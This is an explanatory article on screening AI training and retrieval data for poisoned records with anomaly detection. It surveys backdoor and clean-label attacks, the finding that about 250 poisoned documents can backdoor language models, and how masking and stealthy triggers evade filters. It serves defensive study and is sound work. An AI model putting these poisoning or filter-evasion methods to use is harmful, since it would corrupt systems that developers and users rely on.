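# Anomaly detection for screening AI training and retrieval data

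## How bad records get into training and retrieval data

Anomaly detection is a family of statistical methods for finding items in a collection that differ markedly from the rest. AI developers can apply it to the data their models learn from or look things up in. A program gives each item an anomaly score, a number that measures how unusual it is, and flags every item whose score passes a set threshold. The developers then delete the flagged items or set them aside for review. They hope to catch items that somebody planted to change how the system behaves.

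A *record* is one unit of data that such a filter keeps or removes, such as an image with its label, a prompt with its answer, a web page, or a passage from a document. A *poisoned record* is one that somebody placed or altered on purpose to change a model's behaviour. A *clean record* is one that nobody has tampered with, even if it is badly spelled or makes no sense. The *poison rate* is the share of records in a dataset that are poisoned.

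Poisoning is possible because people who build large models collect data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two routes. In the passive route, an outsider puts corrupted data on the web and waits for a crawler to collect it. In the active route, the outsider sends it directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. Neither route needs much money. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes two cheap methods. The first targets image datasets that are lists of web addresses, some of them on expired domains. Whoever buys those domains controls what later users download from them. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and for COYO-700M it cost as little as $60. The second method targets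 the snapshots of Wikipedia that are published twice a month at known times. A vandal who edits a page just before a snapshot can get the edit into the published copy before a volunteer reverts it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

### Where a filter can sit

A language model gets most of its general ability from *pretraining*, in which developers train it to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Because the collection is so large, a filter placed before pretraining has to use little compute per record, and people can check only a tiny fraction of its decisions by hand.

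*Fine-tuning* is a later, shorter round of training on chosen examples, often prompts paired with good answers, that turns the raw model into a usable assistant. These datasets are far smaller, so a filter can use more computation on each record. They are not necessarily safer, though. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often gather such data from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one.

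A *retrieval collection* is the set of documents that a system searches when a user asks a question. The system gives the best matches to a language model as context, without training the model on them. A filter can score documents as they join the collection, or score only the few that a search returns. Attackers have methods for this setting too, such as writing passages to match a chosen question. One difference favours the defender, which is that deleting a bad passage from the collection ends its influence on future answers, whereas deleting a bad record after training doesn't change the model.

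### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Many filters compare *embeddings* instead of raw pixels or words. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a record, and training places the embeddings of similar records close together. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Cosine similarity measures whether two embeddings point in the same direction:

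cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Similarity ranges from 1 for vectors that point in the same direction to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and it is 0 for perpendicular vectors such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3). Length doesn't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 even though they are 5 units apart. A record that looks unusual by distance can therefore look ordinary by cosine similarity.

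### Kinds of poison

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the classic case from 2017, in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier assigned that class to any image with the patch. It behaved normally on images without the patch, which is why ordinary accuracy tests can miss a backdoor.

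A person looking through that training set might well notice the wrong labels. *Clean-label* poison removes this clue, because the poisoned record has a correct label and looks normal. Restricting attackers to correct labels is realistic, since they often supply data that somebody else labels. In NIST's example of malware detection, anyone can submit a file, but antivirus tools label it.

Goldblum and colleagues describe a clean-label attack from 2018 that works through embeddings. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake one particular photo of a dog, x_t, for a cat. The attacker starts from an ordinary cat picture, x_b, and searches for a slightly altered picture x that minimises

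‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

where f(x) is the embedding of x. The left-hand term pulls the altered picture towards the dog photo in embedding space. The right-hand term keeps its pixels close to the original cat, and β sets the balance between the two. The result still looks like a cat and carries the label "cat". Once enough of these surround the dog photo's embedding, the trained classifier treats that whole neighbourhood as cat, the dog included. There is no trigger here, though attackers can build clean-label backdoors as well; NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned records to work.

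Some attackers poison data simply to lower a model's general accuracy until nobody wants to use it. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter by putting long runs of words from legitimate email into messages that the filter would learn from as spam. The filter came to associate ordinary words with spam and began blocking genuine mail. NIST observes that such attacks usually show up in the model's performance figures. The individual poisoned records may still be hard to find, because they can look statistically much like clean data (Wang and Luan, 2026, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*).

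### Counting hits and misses

Take an invented dataset of 10,000 records, of which 100 are poisoned, and suppose a filter sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The *true-positive rate*, also called recall, is the share of poisoned records that the filter flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean records that it flags (495 of 9,900, or 5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged records that are poisoned (80 of 575, or about 14%). Although the first two rates seem good, about six of every seven flagged records are clean, because clean records outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1.

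The table does not include the *attack success rate*, which is how often the finished system does what the attacker wanted when tested. To measure it here, a researcher would train a model on the 9,425 kept records and try the trigger on, say, 200 prompts; if the planted behaviour appeared 150 times, the rate would be 75%. The only way to find out whether the 20 missed records are enough to produce that result is to train the model.

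### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of text an attacker must plant as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That was mildly reassuring, because 0.1% of a modern pretraining set is an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success actually depends on that percentage.

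They pretrained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

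The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 held-out prompts with and without the trigger. They then compared the *perplexity* of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

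The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. The effect was about the same on both, even though the smaller model's share was more than 20 times larger.

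Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers resumed the pretraining of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison that made it switch from English to German, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again tracked the number of poisoned records the model had seen. The researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records. In all three cases, the language-switching attack passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned records. On the curve they fitted to these results, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned records when the dataset grows a hundredfold, though they warn that other formulas could fit nearly as well.

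The results have substantial limits, most of which Souly and colleagues acknowledge. They tested narrow behaviours that are easy to measure, and a more complicated backdoor might need more records. They did not show that a pretraining backdoor survives realistic safety training. Their simulated safety training, which taught the models to answer German questions in English, cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo and almost to zero for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Continued training on clean data also weakened the backdoors, at varying speeds. However, they cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors did persist through safety training, particularly in larger models, so the question remains open. They also left data filtering to future work, and their poisoned documents, which break off into random tokens, would be among the easiest to detect.

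Because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned records regardless of dataset size, the number left after filtering matters more than the share removed. If an attacker plants N records and the filter has a true-positive rate of r, then N(1 − r) remain. With 250 gibberish documents, a rate of 60% would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiments. To leave the same 100, the filter would need a rate of 96% against 2,500 documents and 99.6% against 25,000. An attacker might be able to plant that many. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that the Wikipedia method could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset, and 25,000 of their documents would be only 0.016% of the text used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

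This arithmetic assumes that the records the filter misses are as effective as the ones it catches, and that it misses them at random. The second assumption is doubtful because records made from one template tend to get similar scores, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or hardly any. An average true-positive rate of 80% over five attacks could mean that the filter caught every bad record in four attacks and none in the fifth.

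A filter that wrongly flagged just 1% of the clean text in the largest dataset would discard about 2.6 billion clean tokens to catch at most 420,000 poisoned ones.

### What official guidance recommends

*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the NSA sheet, which is addressed to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The NSA and its partners tell organisations to run anomaly detection before training and remove suspicious records, and to clean the data again before every training or fine-tuning run. They also tell organisations to remove duplicates and check *provenance*, the recorded origin and handling of a record. For web-scale data, they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe exact methods. They suggest adding clean data to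 outnumber the poisoned examples if these are few, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that more clean data made little difference when it was mixed in with the poison.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gives similar advice in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. It recommends using anomaly detection to filter out adversarial data, tracking where data came from, vetting vendors, and keeping versions of datasets so that tampering can be detected. Neither document gives a true-positive rate that a filter should reach.

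Data sanitisation, the term in NIST's taxonomy for cleaning a training set before training, relies on the observation that poisoned samples "are typically different than regular training samples". NIST adds that, for backdoors, sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy poison. Wang and Luan write that most defences applied at training time remain largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks, because the poisoned records look statistically benign.

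## What an anomaly is, and why poison is expected to be one

NIST's observation that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones does not specify how they differ. A record is an *anomaly*, or outlier, only relative to a reference set and under a particular measure. A medical abstract is ordinary among journal articles but unusual among film reviews. Its length may be typical of both, so a filter that measured only length would pass it in either set. Developers must choose the reference set and the measure before choosing a threshold, and those choices largely determine what the filter can catch.

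### Ways to measure unusualness

In the formulas below, x is a record written as a list of numbers, such as pixels, word counts or an embedding. A higher score means a more unusual record.

The simplest score is the distance to the *centroid*, the average of the reference records. For labelled data, developers usually compute one centroid μ_y for each label y:

score(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calls a filter with this score a sphere defence, because it keeps only the records inside a sphere around the centroid. The paper combines it with a slab defence, which measures distance only along the line between the two class centroids. The slab score is |(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_other)|, where μ_other is the centroid of the other class.

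Plain distance works badly when the numbers in a record vary by very different amounts. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this:

score(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies across the reference set and which numbers rise and fall together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each deviation by that number's standard deviation before combining them. Suppose web pages average 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 500, and 2% misspellings, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A page with 1,500 words and 2% misspellings scores 1, and a page with 1,000 words and 12% misspellings scores 10. Plain distance would instead put the first page 500 units from the average and the second only 10.

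A single centroid is a poor reference when the data fall into several groups. In a collection of English and German pages, it would lie between the two languages, where there may be no pages at all. The *distance to the k-th nearest neighbour* avoids this problem:

score(x) = d(x, x_(k))

where x_(k) is the k-th closest record in the reference set. With k = 5, a planted page with fewer than five near-copies still gets a high score. A related score, the local outlier factor, compares how densely records crowd around x with how densely they crowd around its neighbours.

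An *isolation forest* uses random cuts instead of distances. The program picks one of the numbers at random, picks a random cut-off within its range, and splits the records in two. It repeats this on each part until every record is alone. Unusual records tend to end up alone early. After building many such trees, the program computes

score(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

where E[h(x)] is the average number of splits it took to isolate x, and c(n) is the number expected for a typical record among n. For 256 records, c(n) is about 10.2. A record that needs 10.2 splits on average gets a score of 0.5, and one that needs only 3 gets about 0.82.

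A filter can also use the *likelihood* of a record under a statistical model of the reference data, with score(x) = −log p(x). Long texts are always less probable than short ones, so for text the usual choice is perplexity, which averages over the T tokens:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

A language model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text.

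A program can group similar records into clusters and score each cluster as a whole. A cluster may be suspicious because it contains a very small share of the dataset, or because it is unusually dense, meaning the average cosine similarity between its members is far higher than in other clusters.

### Single and collective anomalies

A single anomaly is a record that is unusual by itself. A collective anomaly is a group of records that is unusual as a whole, though each record may be ordinary. One five-star restaurant review is unremarkable, but 250 of them with almost the same wording would be suspicious.

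Scores for individual records can fail badly on groups of near-identical poisoned records. If an attacker plants 250 near-copies of a page, each copy has 249 very close neighbours, so its distance to the fifth nearest is almost zero. By that measure, the planted pages are among the most ordinary in the collection. Cluster scores can miss a lone poisoned record, because it may join a large cluster of clean ones.

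### Unusual, rare, wrong or poisoned

Whether a record is poisoned depends on what somebody did to it and why, but an anomaly score measures only how the record compares with others. Four cases show how much the two can differ.

A language model trained mainly on the standard language will assign a low probability to a genuine folk tale in a rare dialect, and the tale will have few close neighbours in the data. It is anomalous, but there is nothing wrong with it. Deleting it would remove something the model may have no other chance to learn.

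If a worker accidentally labels a photo of a cat "dog", the photo is ordinary for a cat but far from the centroid for dogs, much like the mislabelled images in the classic backdoor attack. It still counts as a clean record, so removing it is a false positive, though doing so may improve the model.

A cluster score would probably detect 250 near-identical planted pages. But cookie notices, software licences and syndicated news stories also form tight clusters. A dense cluster is worth inspecting, but its density doesn't show who wrote the pages.

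The hardest case is a fluent falsehood, such as a well-written local history page with the wrong opening date for a bridge. Its perplexity is low and its nearest neighbours are accurate pages about the same bridge, so none of the measures above is likely to flag it. A historian who misread a document could have written exactly the same page as an attacker who invented the date, so no score computed from the text alone could distinguish the two cases, though provenance might.

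### How poison can hide itself

Defenders often have to compute the reference from the same data they are trying to clean. The poison then shifts the reference towards itself, which statisticians call *masking*.

Suppose eight records have the values 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 30, 30 and 30, and an attacker planted the three 30s. The mean is 17.5 and the standard deviation is about 9.7, so each 30 lies about 1.3 standard deviations from the mean. A common rule flags values more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. It would miss all three planted values because they raised both the mean and the standard deviation.

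The median and the median absolute deviation are much harder to shift. The median here is 10.5. The distances from it are 0.5 four times, 1.5 once and 19.5 three times. The median of those distances is 1, so the 30s lie 19.5 deviations from the median. Statisticians call such estimates *robust*, but they have a limit. If the attacker adds two more 30s, half of the ten values are poisoned. The median rises to 20.5 and the median absolute deviation to 9.5, which puts the 30s just one deviation from the median.

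Filters often treat each label separately, so poison can approach half of the examples under one label while making up far less of the whole dataset. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. If an attacker poisoned 5% of them at random and gave the poisoned images a single label, 2,500 of the roughly 7,250 images with that label would be poisoned, or about a third.

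Steinhardt and colleagues measured the effect of masking on real data. They trained a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and allowed an attacker to add poison equal to 30% of the 13,007 clean images. When the sphere and slab filters used the true centroids, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%. When the filters used centroids computed from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error from 1% to 40%. This attack placed almost all the poison at a single point, which moved the centroid and rotated the slab until the point fell inside the region the filter allowed. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 dog and fish photos, the error rose from 1% to 22%. With 5% poison or less, however, they could still guarantee that the attacks would do little damage.

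The obvious remedy is a reference set that the attacker cannot alter. The five clean values above have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.63, so a value of 30 lies more than 31 standard deviations from the mean. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes that the defender sets up the filter with clean data that the attacker cannot corrupt. The backdoor detector in *SCR* (2026) also requires a small set of labelled clean records. Somebody has to collect and check the clean data, which must resemble the data that the filter will later score.

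### The argument for screening

The case for using anomaly detection against poison rests on four premises:

1. Poison that changes a model differs measurably from clean data.
2. The defender can see the difference before the real training run.
3. The difference is larger than the natural variation among clean records.
4. An attacker who knows about the filter cannot remove the difference and keep the effect.

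The argument depends on all four premises. For instance, a difference that appears only after a costly training run would violate premise 2, and the dialect text is a problem for premise 3. Premise 4 matters because attackers can often test their poison against a filter before they plant it. If premise 1 is false, the others hardly matter, because there is no difference to find.

### Two early experiments

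*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) found strong support for premise 1 in linear classifiers. The researchers used trusted records to build one outlier detector per class. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, each detector removed any new record that scored higher than 99% of the trusted ones. The attacker adjusted each poisoned record step by step to raise the classifier's error as much as possible.

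On a spam dataset, adding 20% poison raised the test error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and a filter that used the distance to the fifth nearest neighbour brought it back to 11.4%. For handwritten 1s and 7s, the same amount of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filter reduced it to 7.0%. Of the measures compared, the local outlier factor gave the best results on spam but the worst on the digits, probably because density is hard to estimate from only 800 records with 784 numbers each.

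The poison was easy to find because an attacker who cares only about damage pushes poisoned records to the edge of the allowed range, where they can shift a linear classifier the most. When the attackers instead flipped the labels of real records, the poison did less damage but was harder to catch. With 20% poison in the spam data, the error was 18.0% without the filter and still 14.9% with it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) got the opposite result in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They attacked face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images, so that the systems would mistake an attacker for somebody else. One attack needed only 5 poisoned images, all based on a single picture. In another, they faintly blended a pair of purple sunglasses into 57 training images as the trigger. Both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

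They then computed the average of the whole training set and removed the 5% of images farthest from it. That is about 30,000 images if the set has 600,000, and none of them was poisoned. This is probably because the distance between two face photos depends mostly on things like lighting, pose and background, and a faint pair of sunglasses adds very little. Masking can't explain the failure, since a few dozen poisoned images barely move an average over 600,000.

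For the attack with 5 images, the result is weaker evidence than it appears, because removing 5% of the data at random would also miss all five about 77% of the time. Random removal would miss all 57 images in the other attack only about 5% of the time, if each image had the same independent chance of being removed. Chen and colleagues also considered counting the images under each label, because the attacker has to put all the poison under one. They rejected this because the counts in the clean dataset were already very uneven.

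Paudice's and Chen's experiments differ in the attacker's aim, the type of model, the measure and the reference set, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains their different results. The attacker's aim probably matters, though, because an attacker who wants to ruin a classifier's overall accuracy has to outweigh the clean data, while one who wants a backdoor only needs the model to learn one extra association. The records that teach this association can otherwise be quite normal.

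### When damaging poison has to stand out

Experiments can only test the attacks that researchers think of. Steinhardt and colleagues wanted a guarantee, or *certificate*, covering every attack that can pass a given filter.

Suppose the attacker adds poison equal to a fraction ε of the clean data. For any fixed model θ, they define

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any record the filter allows)

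*Loss* is the penalty a model receives for wrong or unsure answers. Against a fixed model θ, the attacker does the most damage by putting every poisoned record at the allowed point where that model has the largest loss. Call the resulting total loss U(θ). The learner chooses the model with the lowest total loss on the data that pass the filter, so its total loss cannot exceed U(θ) for any θ, and the smallest U(θ) gives the tightest bound. The search for that minimum repeatedly finds the worst allowed point for the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce its loss there. The points found along the way also form a real attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound permits, the bound is tight.

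With true centroids and 30% poison, they certified that the test error would stay below 7% on the handwritten digits and 10% on Dogfish. Premise 1 holds in a useful sense for these datasets, because seriously damaging poison would have to lie outside the allowed region. The premise failed on IMDB film reviews, where 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review passed a filter with the true centroids. Each review was a list of 89,527 word indicators, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. That gave the attacker many ways to build a harmful record without going far from the centroid.

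The certificate assumes that the dataset is large enough for training error to predict test error, and that the filter keeps the clean records the model needs. In their illustration, however, Steinhardt and colleagues set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which is a severe cut. The proof also requires a convex loss, which has no misleading local minimum where training can get stuck. This requirement rules out neural networks. The certificate limits only overall test error, so a backdoor that leaves normal accuracy intact could satisfy the bound and still do what the attacker wanted.

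### Backdoors and spare capacity

Manoj and Blum studied backdoors mathematically in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021). In their setting, there are two classes, and the trigger doesn't change a record's true class. The attacker mislabels the triggered records, as in the 2017 patch attack. The attack succeeds if the learner finds a model that fits all the training data, performs well on clean records and misclassifies most records with the trigger.

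They define *memorisation capacity* as the largest number of separate regions in which a type of model can learn any combination of labels without changing its answers on clean data. Some backdoor can meet their conditions if and only if the capacity for regions that a trigger can reach is at least one. The number of poisoned records in their successful attacks does not depend on the size of the clean dataset, much as Souly and colleagues later observed in language models.

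Suppose each record has d numbers but the clean data vary in only s independent directions. A linear classifier then has a memorisation capacity of at least d − s, and the attacker can use any of the remaining directions as a trigger. If d is large enough compared with s, even a direction chosen at random will probably work, so the attacker doesn't need to see the training data. If the clean data fill the whole space, the capacity can be zero.

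This partly supports premise 1. In this theory, records with the trigger lie where clean records never occur, so they always differ from clean records, but the difference may be tiny under a particular measure. Suppose each clean record has three numbers, the third is always 0, and the trigger changes it to 0.1. If the centroid is at the origin, adding the trigger to the record (3, 4, 0) increases its distance from the centroid from 5 to 5.001.

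The Mahalanobis distance does much better, because it takes into account that the third number hardly ever varies. If a fraction p of the records have the trigger, the third number has a mean of 0.1p and a standard deviation of 0.1√(p(1 − p)). In that direction, a poisoned record therefore lies

0.1(1 − p) / (0.1√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

standard deviations from the mean. The size of the trigger cancels out. At a poison rate of 1%, the result is about 10, which is very conspicuous. At 30% it is only 1.5, which is masking again. High dimensions cause another problem. In an embedding with 2,048 numbers, ordinary deviations add up to a typical Mahalanobis distance of about 45, and a trigger that is 10 deviations out in one direction raises that only to about 46. The difference exists, but defenders may need to know which direction to look in.

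Manoj and Blum also proved that, under certain conditions, filtering out enough of a backdoor's poisoned data is nearly equivalent to training a model that resists the backdoor, since an algorithm for either task can be converted into one for the other. The proof assumes that poison makes up at most a third of the data for one conversion and a sixth for the other. It also assumes that the defender knows every change the attacker might make, though not which one the attacker chose. In practice, defenders rarely know all the possible changes.

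Cryptographers have shown that some backdoors are undetectable in a much stronger sense, but those results concern an attacker with more control than a data poisoner has. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that leaves the model statistically almost indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, even to a person who can read every weight. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that poisoning influences a model only indirectly, through the data, and can leave separable traces in what the model learns.

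*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a related argument about triggers such as a particular sentence structure or writing style. Attackers call these triggers stealthy because they evade particular detectors, but that doesn't make them impossible to reconstruct. The paper finds that reconstructing such a trigger is no harder than installing it if the investigator has comparable examples, which a defender who hasn't yet found any poison doesn't have.

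### When a trigger is just another feature

In Manoj and Blum's theory, triggers lie outside the clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger can just as well be something that clean data already contain. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and kept the correct label "cat". A model trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else.

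They could also exploit a pattern without changing the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photo makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier likely to answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers push classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 towards "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

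Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature. A procedure that flagged every unusual association would also flag the tennis balls. Khaddaj and colleagues give examples rather than a formal proof of impossibility, but the examples are enough to show that premise 1 cannot be true of every possible trigger. Trusted clean data would help, because a defender could check whether cats wear hats more often in the new data than in the trusted data. But a small trusted set would also lack many genuine but rare kinds of cat picture, and these would look just as new as the hats.

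Existing defences therefore depend on assumptions, which Khaddaj and colleagues sort into four groups. The first is that poisoned and clean records separate in a model's learned features, but an attacker can deliberately prevent this. The second is that the trigger is small or has a simple shape, which isn't true if the trigger is a hat. The third is that learning from the poison doesn't help the model with clean records, but clean-label poison can violate this. The fourth is that every feature the model needs appears in more records than the attacker can poison. This assumption can provide firm guarantees, but many useful features in real datasets are rare.

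They propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average output on records with some feature when exactly k of its training records have that feature. The output here measures how firmly the model favours the label that a record carries. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the model. If a backdoor works, the output on triggered records must be low without poison and high with all of it, so it has to rise steeply somewhere in between. A natural feature could still be stronger. In that case, the researchers argue, that feature would make a better backdoor than the planted one, and a defence would have no reason to prefer flagging the planted one.

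To test this, they carried out eight attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1.5% to 10% of the training data. For each attack, they trained 100,000 small models on random subsets of the data and estimated how much each training record affected the models' answers on every other record. They then searched for groups of records that strongly reinforced one another, and removed the 10% of records that appeared in such groups most often (20% in one case). Filtering raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival defence by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that poison doesn't help the model with clean records, recovered slightly more accuracy on triggered images in six of the eight attacks but did much worse in one.

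The assumption about strength also failed in one of the attacks with 5% poison. A random half of the data already contained so many triggered images that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Ranking records by estimated strength then put a poisoned record above a clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained on random subsets containing 30% of the data instead, the figure rose to 99%. They could make that correction because they knew which images they had poisoned.

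This version of premise 1 concerns a record's effect on a model rather than the record's appearance, so it also covers poison that looks completely normal. However, applying it takes a great deal of computation, and nobody could train 100,000 copies of a large language model to screen its data.

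## Distances and clusters in a model's learned features

Some methods need less compute than Khaddaj and colleagues' method. They train a single model on the suspect data, then check its embeddings of the records for distances and clusters that aren't visible in the raw data.

A one-pixel trigger, like the faint sunglasses in the face recognition attack, barely affects the distance between raw images, because it changes only three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Training, however, rewards a classifier for ignoring the background and using the trigger. If every image with a brown pixel in the middle is labeled "bird", that pixel predicts the label perfectly, and the model is likely to encode it strongly.

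Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compared 5,000 clean images with 500 poisoned ones with the same label. No measure they tried on the raw pixels separated the two groups. Projecting the model's embeddings onto their direction of greatest variation separated the groups clearly, but the lengths of the clean and poisoned embeddings overlapped a good deal.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues made a similar comparison on handwritten digits in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They poisoned 10% of each class and split the images under each label into two clusters. Clustering the learned features correctly sorted 99.97% of images as clean or poisoned, while clustering the raw pixels managed only 58.6%, which is worse than calling every image clean.

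Their explanation is that a mislabelled image still resembles its true class. If an attacker labels stickered stop signs as speed limit signs, a model that performs well on clean data must still distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed limit signs, so the poisoned signs tend to end up near the other stop signs. The model has had no comparable training in distinguishing one speed limit sign from another. This reasoning is much weaker for clean-label poison, which belongs to the class on its label.

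The defender has to train a first model on the suspect data, use it only to compute embeddings, and discard it because it may contain the backdoor. The defender then trains a second model on the filtered data, which would roughly double the compute needed to train a large language model. A public encoder, which others have already trained to turn pictures or text into embeddings, avoids the first run, but it has never learned the trigger, so its embeddings may not represent the trigger strongly.

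### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. Train a model on all the data and compute the embedding R(x) of every record.
2. For each label, subtract the average embedding R̄ from every embedding.
3. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred embeddings vary most.
4. Score each record by its squared projection onto that direction: score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
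5. Remove the highest-scoring records under each label and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose 90 clean records and 10 poisoned ones share a label. Both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, but the poison is shifted by 6 along one axis. The overall average on that axis is then 0.6, and the variance is

1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6² ≈ 4.2

Every other axis has a variance of 1, so the method picks the right direction. The average score is 5.4² + 1, or about 30, for poisoned records and 0.6² + 1, or about 1.4, for clean ones. If the values follow a bell curve, a threshold of 9 catches about 99% of the poisoned records and flags less than 1% of the clean ones.

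With a shift of 1, the variance on that axis is only 1.09, and the average scores are 1.8 for the poison and 1.0 for the clean records. No threshold separates the two groups. A threshold of 4 would catch about 14% of the poison and flag about 5% of the clean records. The method might not find the right axis, because with 100 records another axis could easily have a variance above 1.09 by chance.

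Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the records under a label, and let σ² be the largest variance that either group has in any direction. A good threshold exists if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

"Good" here means that the fraction of clean records scoring above the threshold and the fraction of poisoned records scoring below it are both less than ε. At a poison rate of 10%, the clean and poisoned averages must be at least 7.7 standard deviations apart. At 1%, they must be at least 24.5 apart. Rare poison is harder to find because it contributes less to the variance. The condition is strict enough to work even for awkwardly shaped data, so the method can succeed without meeting it, as it does in the example with a shift of 6.

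In their main tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones under one label. Before filtering, the backdoors worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered test images. One round of filtering removed all the poisoned images in nine of 16 tests and left at most 57 in the others. After retraining, the models gave triggered images the attacker's label at a rate within one percentage point of that of a model trained on clean data. Accuracy on normal images stayed at 92% to 93%.

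The two tests that left the most poison were the two where the backdoor had worked least well before filtering, which fits the idea that the method detects what the model has learned. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into a single class of "pets" to see whether greater natural variation would hide the poison, but at most six poisoned images remained.

The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned records. The method then removes 1.5 times that many records from every label, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose. With a limit of 500, it would remove 7,500 images across CIFAR-10's ten labels, and at least 7,000 of them would be clean.

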